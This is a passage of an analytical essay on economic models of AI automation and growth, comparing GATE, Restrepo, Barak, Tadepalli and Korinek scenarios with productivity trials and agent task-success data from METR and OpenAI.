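C is the effective compute of the largest training run, increased somewhat if models can think for longer. Automation begins to spread at C₀ and is complete at T, which is 10^36 FLOP by default. Between C₀ and T, every tenfold increase in C adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks automated. For example, if 10% of tasks are automated at C₀ and T is a million times C₀, each tenfold increase adds 15 points.

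The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". Their number in each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute that one worker's job requires. With the default settings, output is then

output = constant × (Σ (human workers + digital workers)^ρ)^(0.65 / ρ) × capital^0.35

The sum runs over all tasks, and tasks that AI can't do have no digital workers. The parameter ρ equals (σ − 1) / σ, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The default ρ of −0.65 makes σ about 0.61, so tasks are complements, and those left to humans limit how much the others can add to output. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol.

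The equation also gives a ceiling on output at each stage. The table shows how far output could rise above its level without automation, assuming that digital workers are unlimited in the automated tasks and other capital stays fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if displaced workers can't change tasks | Ceiling if they all move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 40% | 1.7× | 2.3× |
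| 70% | 3.3× | 7.3× |
| 90% | 10× | 45× |

Output can grow very fast while automation is spreading, even if the ceilings are low. Going from 30% to 40% of tasks automated within one year would allow output to grow by 29% that year if displaced workers move, and by 17% if they don't. The ceilings also depend heavily on the elasticity. At σ = 0.17, the lowest value that *GATE* allows, the ceilings at 40% automation drop to 1.5 if displaced workers move and 1.07 if they don't.

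### What GATE predicts

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. In the model, growth exceeds 30% a year, which economists call explosive, when AI can do 50% to 70% of tasks. The actual world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year.

Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions that might slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it; investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will never get past 30% of tasks; and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is about 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to growth in the best years of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the 20th century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

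The dates are much less credible than this pattern. In the default run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The run also has $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output, whereas buyers spent $196 billion on AI chips that year. Investment is so high because the model has a single planner with perfect foresight deciding for the whole world, and full automation would replace work that now earns people about $50 trillion a year. Adding the research and investor frictions lowers the initial investment only to about 15% of world output. Investment determines how quickly effective compute grows, so a model that overstates investment this much will also predict automation too early.

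The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Their objections go beyond the date:

- Every pair of tasks has the same elasticity of substitution, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus substitute for each other exactly as well as any other two tasks. Benzell argues that the few tasks that are very close complements will hold the economy back, even if most tasks aren't.
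- Nobody knows the shape of the curve from compute to automation. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028.
- Digital workers can do physical tasks without anyone having to build robots for them.
- The settings hardly allow for a world in which growth doesn't take off. With the highest compute requirement on offer, 10^41 FLOP, Benzell still got 10% growth in 2030.

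They also found the model too conservative in one respect, because AI in it improves only computing technology. Fradkin thought the model was mainly useful for getting technologists to state their assumptions in terms economists can examine.

Potlogea and Ho, replying to critics in general, concede several of these points, including those about robots and the slow spread of new technology. But they say that other critics find the model too conservative, and that adding bottlenecks until the results look normal would mean choosing the answer in advance. They conclude that people should not be confident either way about explosive growth. Epoch AI had already advised against reading the outputs as precise predictions when it released the model.

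Leaving out robots makes the predicted automation too early, while leaving out other technological progress makes the predicted growth too slow. Nobody has measured which error is larger, so we can't assume they cancel out. Most of the objections don't affect the calculation of the ceilings, but it only gives growth for an assumed speed of automation. Benzell's point about close complements does affect the calculation, because a few tasks with a very low elasticity of substitution could keep the ceilings close to 1 until AI can do them. Models that start from tasks don't need a curve from compute to automation, but they have to get the speed of automation from another source.

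### When the amount of compute sets the date

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute. The amount done of any task is

work done = human labor + compute assigned / α

where α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Algorithmic progress lowers α, possibly from infinity, when a task goes from impossible to merely expensive. The total amount of compute, Q, grows at a rate chosen outside the model.

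Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which the economy can grow without. In this model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Output then grows at the same rate as Q, wages settle at the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

In Restrepo's model, output ends up proportional to compute, as in Nordhaus's accelerating case, but growth doesn't accelerate. Restrepo fixes the growth of compute in advance, whereas in Nordhaus's model rising output pays for ever more compute. This difference determines whether there is a singularity.

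Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives cognitive and physical work different values of α. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find effortless, such as picking up an object, can take far more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics. In Bara's numerical example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 FLOP and an hour of physical work takes 10^21. AI can take over a kind of work once total compute is enough to replace all the human hours, which happens after

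years = ln(α × hours of labor / initial compute) / g

Bara sets g, the continuous growth rate of total compute, at 0.2, or 22% a year. At that rate, the tenfold growth needed to cover cognitive work takes 11.5 years, and the 100-million-fold growth needed to cover physical work takes 92 years.

That growth rate, 22% a year (g = 0.2), is far too low. Chip performance per dollar rises about 49% a year, so compute would grow that slowly only if spending on chips fell by about 18% every year. The amount of AI computing power sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and the installed total has grown a little faster. With 2.5-fold growth, g is ln 2.5, or 0.92, which divides every waiting time by 0.92 / 0.2 = 4.6.

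The example's starting values are also wrong. Bara's introduction puts world AI compute at about 10^22 FLOP per second, but the example uses 10^22 FLOP per year, about a third of what one H100 chip can do in a year. The example also sets the labor supply at a billion hours a year, which is the work of only 500,000 full-time workers. The corrected rows below use the yearly total for 10^22 FLOP per second and a labor supply of 3.6 billion workers worldwide at 2,000 hours a year each.

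| Starting values | Work | Years at 22% a year | Years at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bara's | Cognitive | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Bara's | Physical | 92 | 20 |
| Corrected | Cognitive | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected | Physical | 50 | 11 |

None of these rows is a usable forecast, although the ratio of 4.6 holds whatever the starting values. The corrected figures imply that the world had enough compute in 2025 to replace all cognitive work more than 400 times over. Since that didn't happen, either 10^14 FLOP is much too low an estimate for an hour of such work, or something other than compute prevented it. For tasks that no AI system can do at any price, α is still infinite. The date when AI can do them depends on when somebody finds a method, and more chips bring it forward only if they help find one.

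The forecast for output also depends on how fast compute grows. Bara assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between cognitive and physical work, each with a share of one half. Once AI does all the cognitive work while people still do the physical work, output grows at half the continuous growth rate of compute. Output would then grow 10.5% a year if compute grows 22% a year, and 58% a year if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Growth of 58% a year in the world economy seems implausible while people still do the physical work. With an elasticity below 1, physical work would increasingly limit output, and growth would slow toward the growth rate of labor.

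### Price, quantity and reach

The price of computing helps determine what an hour of AI work costs, and so whether an employer would choose it over a person. Installed capacity limits how much AI work can be done at once, and effective training compute determines which tasks AI can do. *GATE* models all three factors, while Nordhaus's model includes only the first two, as A and K.

The table uses *GATE*'s figure of 70% a year for algorithmic efficiency, the measured trends for hardware and training compute, and the earlier example in which each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds 15 percentage points.

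| What the trend sets | Calculation | Change in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of AI work on a given task | 1.49 × 1.7 | falls 2.5-fold |
| Number of digital workers for that task | 2.5 × 1.7 | rises 4.3-fold |
| Share of tasks AI can do | 5 × 1.7 | rises 14 percentage points |

A forecaster who uses the wrong trend in one of these calculations may make assumptions without noticing. Adding 45 percentage points to the share of automated tasks takes a 1,000-fold rise in effective training compute, or about three years at the combined rate in the last row. Using chip performance per dollar instead gives 17 years, but assumes that budgets for the largest training run stay flat and algorithms stop improving. Using installed capacity gives seven and a half years, but assumes that the largest run keeps a constant share of the world's chips and, again, that algorithms stop improving. The opposite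 mistake is to treat growth in training compute as growth in the AI workforce, since a larger training run doesn't add chips to run the finished model on.

Using the same 1.7 multiplier in every row is a simplification. *GATE*'s documentation notes that some methods, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, greatly reduce the compute needed for existing abilities but add few new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research, gives the two effects separate elasticities. A 1% advance in technology raises the research done per unit of compute by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ percent. If η is high and μ is low, AI research needs much less compute but still has to wait for people to do their tasks.

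In that model, "compute" means only the chips that run automated researchers, so adding compute is equivalent to adding labor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research as a combination of cognitive labor, human or AI, and the compute used in the research itself, for example to run experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, a shortage of chips for experiments can hold back progress no matter how many AI researchers there are.

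## Economic models driven by the tasks AI can do

A task-based economic model still has to convert a time horizon into the share of work AI can do, which depends on how much work consists of long tasks.

### From task length to a share of work

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the conversion in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (November 2025). He assumes that in a given industry, the share of tasks that take a person longer than T falls in proportion to 1/T. If half the tasks take more than an hour, a quarter take more than two hours and an eighth take more than four. Suppose also that an agent can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. Then

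share of tasks left to people = constant / time horizon

and each doubling of the horizon halves that share. Barak rounds the doubling time to six months. Going from 50% of tasks automated to 31/32, or about 97%, takes four halvings, and therefore two years. The answer doesn't depend on when AI reaches 50%, which Barak doesn't try to predict. He thinks real work is messier than benchmarks by some roughly constant factor, which would delay the start without changing the pace.

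The table keeps Barak's rule, in which one doubling halves the remaining share, and changes only the doubling time.

| Measure | Doubling time | Time from 50% to 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Task length, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 14 months |
| Training compute | 5.2 months | 21 months |
| Task length, trend since 2019 | 196 days | 26 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | nearly 7 years |

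If AI could do half the tasks in some industry today, it would be able to do 97% of them in early 2028 on the fastest trend and in late 2033 on the slowest. That gap of more than five years matters to workers in the industry and to governments planning for it.

There is no evidence that the rule holds for all of these measures, and for hardware it has already failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. If each of those nearly 27 doublings had halved the work left to people, people would now be doing about a hundred-millionth of the work they did then.

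It is more defensible to apply the rule only to task length and convert the other measures into task length first. Each doubling of training compute has come with 0.8 horizon doublings since 2019, or 1.4 at the latest rate, so a doubling of compute would remove between 43% and 62% of the remaining work. If AI budgets stopped growing and compute grew only as fast as chips improve, going from 50% to 97% would take between five and nine years. The bottom row of the table is therefore a reasonable guess if spending has leveled off, but not if it is still growing.

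The rule could instead be the one in *GATE*, where each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points to the share of automated tasks. At 15 points per tenfold increase, going from 50% to 97% takes about ten doublings instead of four. With a doubling every 5.2 months, that is four and a half years instead of 21 months.

Barak calls his own assumption extremely aggressive. It describes what AI could do, not what employers would use it for, and it departs from the trend of the past 80 years, when the automated share of tasks rose slowly and roughly linearly. He also considers a milder alternative, in which AI automates about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, going from 50% to 97% would take 29 years.

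### How much work is in long tasks

The share of tasks AI can automate also differs from the share of working hours, because long tasks are few but take up a lot of time. Suppose tasks range from one hour to 1,000 hours and their number follows Barak's 1/T rule. Lengthening the horizon from 2 hours to 32 raises the automated share of tasks from 50% to 97%, but raises the automated share of working hours only from 10% to 50%. The rule has to apply to hours if it is to describe how much labor AI can replace.

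Karthik Tadepalli does this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He assumes that above some length, the hours of work in tasks follow a Pareto tail, which means that the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls by the same factor every time T doubles:

share of work left to people = constant × horizon^(−k)

The tail index k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. Barak's rule corresponds to k = 1. Tadepalli's main estimate is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. His other estimates range from 0.52 to 1.87.

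| Tail index | Basis | Remaining work automated per doubling | 50% to 97% at 3.6 months | 50% to 97% at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | METR's tasks above one hour | 30% | 28 months | 50 months |
| 1 | Barak's assumption | 50% | 14 months | 26 months |
| 1.31 | METR's tasks above four hours | 60% | 11 months | 20 months |
| 1.87 | programmers' own tasks above four hours | 73% | 8 months | 14 months |

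Varying the tail index within this range changes the answer by a factor of 3.6, while switching between the two task-length trends changes it by a factor of 1.8. Choosing a doubling time therefore leaves the larger uncertainty unresolved.

The evidence for the tail is limited. The estimate of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks, because METR has timed people on few long tasks. The estimate of 1.87 is probably too high, because the programmers were asked to submit tasks of two hours or less.

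I also suspect that 1.31 is too high. For an exact Pareto tail, the index for hours is one less than the index for the number of tasks. Tadepalli's fit to the number of tasks above four hours gives 1.74, which would imply 0.74 for hours. Each doubling would then automate 40% of the remaining work. The two figures probably disagree because the longest task with a measured human time took 18.5 hours, so the sample is missing the very long tasks that would account for much of the work. With only 15 tasks, neither figure is precise.

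### When failures don't depend much on length

Both calculations assume that an agent succeeds up to its horizon and fails beyond it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested how success varies with task length across the wider economy. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations, had 41 language models attempt examples of them, and asked experienced workers to rate the answers. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits.

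The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than on METR's tasks. At that pace, under Barak's rule, AI's success rate would rise from 50% to 97% in 11 months. But the average failure rate halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so the four halvings needed for that rise would take about 9 to 11 years.

Both rates can be right because success hardly depended on task length. A task ten times as long had a success rate only about 7 percentage points lower. Doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.08, compared with about 1.8 on METR's tasks. When the curve is this flat, a small improvement greatly changes the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time. The curve fitted to all the models together, including some from 2024, crosses 50% at about 100 hours. In roughly half of the occupational groups, length had no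 statistically significant effect on success, so a time horizon for those groups is almost useless for estimating the share of work AI can do.

The study by Mertens and colleagues is limited to tasks with a text component on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Workers also judged single answers, not the work of agents using tools to carry out a project. Still, these tasks are much closer to ordinary office work than METR's are, and I think the slow fall in failures is a better guide to that kind of work than the fast growth in horizons.

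Even slow progress could bring high success rates soon, because models were already succeeding on more than 70% of 1.5-hour tasks by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length, or 78% to 91% if the result has to be better than an average worker's. They consider this a fast scenario because it assumes progress won't slow down.

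An AI that succeeds 90% of the time across tasks of every length also has different consequences from one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks. If nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, someone has to check them all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck to growth is the cost of this checking rather than the cost of automation.

### Bottleneck tasks

Checking is one example of a bottleneck task, meaning a task that production can't do without and that more of something else can't replace. Barak uses a simplified model by the economist Benjamin Jones to show how such tasks limit the gains from automation:

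output per worker = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / λ)

Here ρ is the share of work that people still do, and λ is AI's productivity on the rest as a multiple of a person's. Output per worker starts at 1. If a project takes 100 hours and AI does half of it instantly, 50 hours remain, and the same people can finish twice as many projects. Making AI faster at its half cannot raise output further.

| AI's productivity relative to a person | 50% automated | 75% automated | 97% automated |
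|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3× | 1.6× | 1.9× |
| 10 times | 1.8× | 3.1× | 7.8× |
| 100 times | 2.0× | 3.9× | 24× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 4× | 32× |

The caps of 2 and 32 assume that tasks can't replace one another at all and that people can move to whatever work remains. If tasks can partly replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and labor as the only input besides AI, the caps rise to 4 and 1,024. The difference between 32 and 1,024 would matter to almost no one, but the difference between 2 and 4 matters a great deal for an economy in which AI does half the tasks.

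A short doubling time doesn't bring fast economic growth if AI's abilities improve in only part of the economy. Barak puts cognitive labor at about 30% of output or more. At 30%, automating all of it would raise output by at most 43% in this model. Automating the whole software industry, which is about 2% of the economy, would add 2%.

If AI went from doing 50% of cognitive work to doing 97%, the cap on total output would rise by 20%. That is growth of about 16% a year if the change takes 14 months, but less than 3% a year if it takes nearly seven years. The doubling time determines how quickly the gain arrives, but not its size. Growth falls back afterward unless AI has also begun to do physical work or speed up research in other fields.

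In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth accelerates only once AI has taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks, which he calls weak links, and that this delays the large gains. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity on a given task in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automation therefore come mainly over time, because it moves tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines.

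The resulting forecasts vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from the paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable only after 2100. In the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mostly because he thinks automation will happen earlier. Much of this disagreement is about the speed of automation, and the choice of measure affects forecasts of that speed.

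The share of tasks that AI can do may not be the right summary of how much a job gains from AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps and lets AI do several in a row. A firm may then give AI a step that a person would do better, because the steps on either side are already automated. Two jobs in which AI can do half the steps can therefore gain very different amounts, depending on whether those steps are next to each other.

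### Capability and efficiency

Bottlenecks matter more when AI's output feeds back into its own improvement. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model in which output can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli considers AI research alone and asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

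His answer depends on improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A model that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient, even though most people would call it more capable.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a laboratory with 100 human researchers, using his elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Research output is in units of one researcher's work.

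| AI labor that the chips can supply | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 97% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers | 200 | 200 |
| 10,000 researchers | about 550 | about 9,800 |
| Unlimited | about 590 | about 800,000 |

In the top row, better capability adds nothing, because the chips can run only 100 researchers' worth of AI however many tasks it can do. In the left-hand column, a hundredfold increase in AI labor less than triples output, because people still have to do half the tasks. Long-run progress is therefore limited by whichever improves more slowly, AI capability or the amount of AI labor.

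New ideas also get harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double the supply of AI labor, and it also has to more than double the limit set by the remaining human tasks. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research labor

capability return = k × s × growth of horizon / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labor)

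The factor s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better methods, which he puts at 46%. He leaves out growth from extra training compute because the question is what happens when compute stays fixed. With horizons doubling every 131 days, the capability return is 3.45. The efficiency return is 1.07, just above the threshold.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't, and in 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but capability didn't. He warns that 49% is not a probability, since it depends on how he chose the ranges. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

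His result therefore depends very little on which task-length doubling time is right. Using the 196-day trend instead lowers the capability return to 2.3, and using 3.6 months raises it to 4.1, both still well above the efficiency return. My lower estimate of the tail index, 0.74, would give a capability return of about 1.9. Knowing the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, while knowing the exact growth rate of horizons would remove almost none.

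Efficiency is hard to measure. In Tadepalli's central estimate, it doubles about every nine months, but that rate is an average of four estimates ranging from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The most suitable of the four tracks how much less computation models need to reach a fixed score on science questions, but it covers only a few open models over a short period. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, found that the results of a RAND model of economic growth depended most on how much compute it takes to run one AI agent, which is a similar measure to efficiency, and on how much of the economy's income goes into compute.

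The model doesn't account for how a shortage of chips for experiments could limit research. It also can't represent an acceleration driven by superhuman judgment, because AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as an efficiency gain. In the model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so it doesn't apply to research that AI has fully automated.

### Three scenarios for 2030

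*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the whole US economy up to 2030. It separates cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which make up 62% of employment, from all others. AI affects only the tasks in cognitive occupations. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the work left to people limits output.

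Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI affects, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity when they do, how often it replaces a worker rather than helping one, and how many new tasks appear for people. To a first approximation,

productivity gain = 0.6 × share of tasks affected × share of use × gain per use

where 0.6 is labor's share of income. In the middle scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

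| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of use on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive workers' wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
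| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Wages outside the cognitive occupations rise because workers there do the bottleneck tasks. As cognitive work gets cheaper, the economy needs more of other kinds of work, and office workers who lose their jobs can't quickly become electricians. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost the same as without AI, so nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

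In all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the path of AI capability starts from the same observation for mid-2026, drawn from how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, that AI affects 14% of tasks. Each path then follows an S-shaped curve to an assumed value for 2030: 20%, 30% or 50%. Korinek and colleagues chose these values to cover the range of an earlier study that rated which tasks language models could feasibly help with. They don't base any of the paths on trends in task length, training compute or hardware, and they don't compare such trends.

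These paths imply that the share of cognitive work AI doesn't yet affect halves about every 18 years in the modest scenario, every six years in the substantial one and every 21 months in the extreme one. Barak's rule gives a much faster decline than even the extreme scenario, whichever of METR's trends is used. With a halving every 196 days, AI could do more than 99% of cognitive work by 2030. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the starting figure measures actual use, which lags behind what AI can do. But if we take the task-length trend at face value, AI's effect on cognitive work could grow faster than in the extreme scenario.

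Faster capability growth alone would have a limited effect on the results. If AI could do all cognitive work by 2030, the formula's productivity gain would rise from 14% to 18% with the extreme scenario's other settings. With the modest scenario's other settings, the gain would be only about 2%, because people would use AI for only a fifth of what it could do and gain little each time.

The results also depend on how quickly the economy can build more capital, including data centers. When Korinek and colleagues vary only that assumption in the extreme scenario, GDP ends up between 21% and 43% higher than without AI, and the average wage between 9% lower and 30% higher. Their model doesn't distinguish compute from other capital, so a forecast of chip supply can't be entered into it directly. It also leaves out progress in robotics and any feedback from research to further automation, so it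 can't produce the kind of acceleration that Tadepalli studies.

In the model in *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. The transition therefore takes longer the more tasks differ in difficulty, and less time the faster machines get cheaper. Latham-Proença considered using METR's task-length doubling times of 196 and 131 days to estimate when the transition would happen, but decided against it because he or she doesn't think anyone can measure the spread of difficulty or the fall in costs well enough to calculate a date.

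The model instead assumes a transition of 15 years, with a few years for software and AI research and roughly another decade for construction, power, factories and regulation. Growth then reaches 7.7% a year if machines take over half of the work people do now, 12.1% if they take over three quarters, and 18% if they take over all of it. Latham-Proença treats the 15 years as tentative and lets users choose anything from 5 to 30. A shorter doubling time for task length would mostly shorten the software and research phase, since power plants would still take as long to build.

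## Evidence from workplaces, AI laboratories and economists' forecasts

Growth models have to assume how much useful work a more capable AI can do. Since 2024, researchers have measured this by timing people who work with different AI models, and AI developers have begun to publish how often agents finish the tasks that staff give them. Most of these studies found gains, but much smaller than the growth in training compute or task length would suggest.

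### The same work with different models

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two randomized trials that gave participants different AI models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators did one task unaided and five more either alone or with one of 13 language models. Each text took ten minutes without AI and about seven with it. For every tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators took 12.3% less time and earned 16.1% more per minute, including bonuses for quality. Slower translators saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, while faster ones saved 4.9%.

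A second paper by Merali, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), reports a similar trial with more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and evaluating vendor contracts. People given one of 13 models earned 81% more base pay per minute than people without one. Working time fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released, and by about 6% for each tenfold increase in training compute.

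Merali uses these two results to split the yearly gain between compute and everything else. Training compute grew 6.1-fold a year among the models in the trial, so on a logarithmic scale

yearly gain from compute = 0.061 × log₁₀ 6.1 ≈ 0.048

yearly gain in total ≈ 0.083

Compute therefore accounts for a little under 60% of the gain (Merali gives 56% in one place and 58% in another), and better methods account for the rest. This split is very uncertain. The effect of compute has a p-value of 0.31, so the data are compatible with compute having contributed nothing or the whole gain. Models with more compute also tend to be newer, so part of the 6% probably comes from better methods.

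The gain was smaller for multi-step work. Newer models cut working time by 10.7% a year on analysis and writing. The reduction was 4.8% a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had only a chat window and had to carry out those steps themselves, so the trial gives little evidence about agents that can operate the software.

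The people in the trial also limited what the best models could contribute. When Merali had the models do the analytical tasks alone, the models' grades rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. People working with a model averaged about 4.3 regardless of which model they used. They improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay.

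Among METR's models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about a fivefold increase in task length. In Merali's trials, the same increase in compute was associated with 6% to 12% less working time. If the time a task takes fell by 8% a year, halving it would require more than eight years of model progress. Forecasting such a slow rate from training compute or task length requires a separate estimate of how people use the models.

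### Software developers

METR has tested AI tools on the kind of work its time horizons are meant to represent. Between February and June 2025, it randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers were doing on their own projects. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, but they believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The best agents at the time had time horizons of one to two hours.

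Part of the explanation may be that time horizons are based on how long tasks take newcomers. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, as METR's contractors did, a one-hour horizon corresponds to work that a maintainer would finish in 3 to 12 minutes. An agent that succeeds at half of such tasks saves little time, and the developer still has to explain each task and check the result. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, from November 2025, corresponds to between 18 minutes and about an hour of a maintainer's work, so it could save more time.

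METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers from the earlier study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, and Bowley warns against quoting the 18% as a finding.

METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that some developers kept tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up. Others ran agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer showed how much they got done. METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the speedup measured in the raw data.

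*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who benefited most had an estimated speedup of 25%. The speedup may have been larger than any of these on the tasks that developers held back from the study, but nobody has measured it.

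### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

AI developers can observe agents on real work without asking anyone to work without them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete, without human intervention, the research tasks that staff delegate to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures for tasks of two lengths.

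| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These four numbers allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve like METR's puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, only somewhat slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. But METR's horizons were 14 to 18 times as long, at about 12 hours in February and perhaps a work week by autumn.

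Time horizons on OpenAI's research work therefore seem to trail those on METR's tasks by about four doublings, or 14 months at METR's latest rate. If the lag stays that short, METR's horizons are a useful leading indicator for this kind of work. But the evidence is thin. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. The March horizon is also well below the shortest tasks in the table.

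The failure rate gives a less optimistic forecast. It fell from 77% to 54% on the shorter tasks and from 87% to 65% on the longer ones, halving about every 14 to 17 months. At that pace, going from 50% success to 97% would take four and a half to five and a half years. Under Boaz Barak's rule, in which every doubling of the horizon halves the remaining work, the same improvement would take 14 months at METR's latest rate.

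Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The odds of success were 11 times as high for the monitoring tasks. On the October curve, making a task about 40 times as long would lower the odds by the same factor. It is therefore hard to predict from length alone whether an agent will finish a three-hour task.

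The word "unaided" matters too, because in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system judged the outcomes and estimated those times, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. In interviews for the November report, researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, although they credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with helping to find key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

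### Epoch AI's own work

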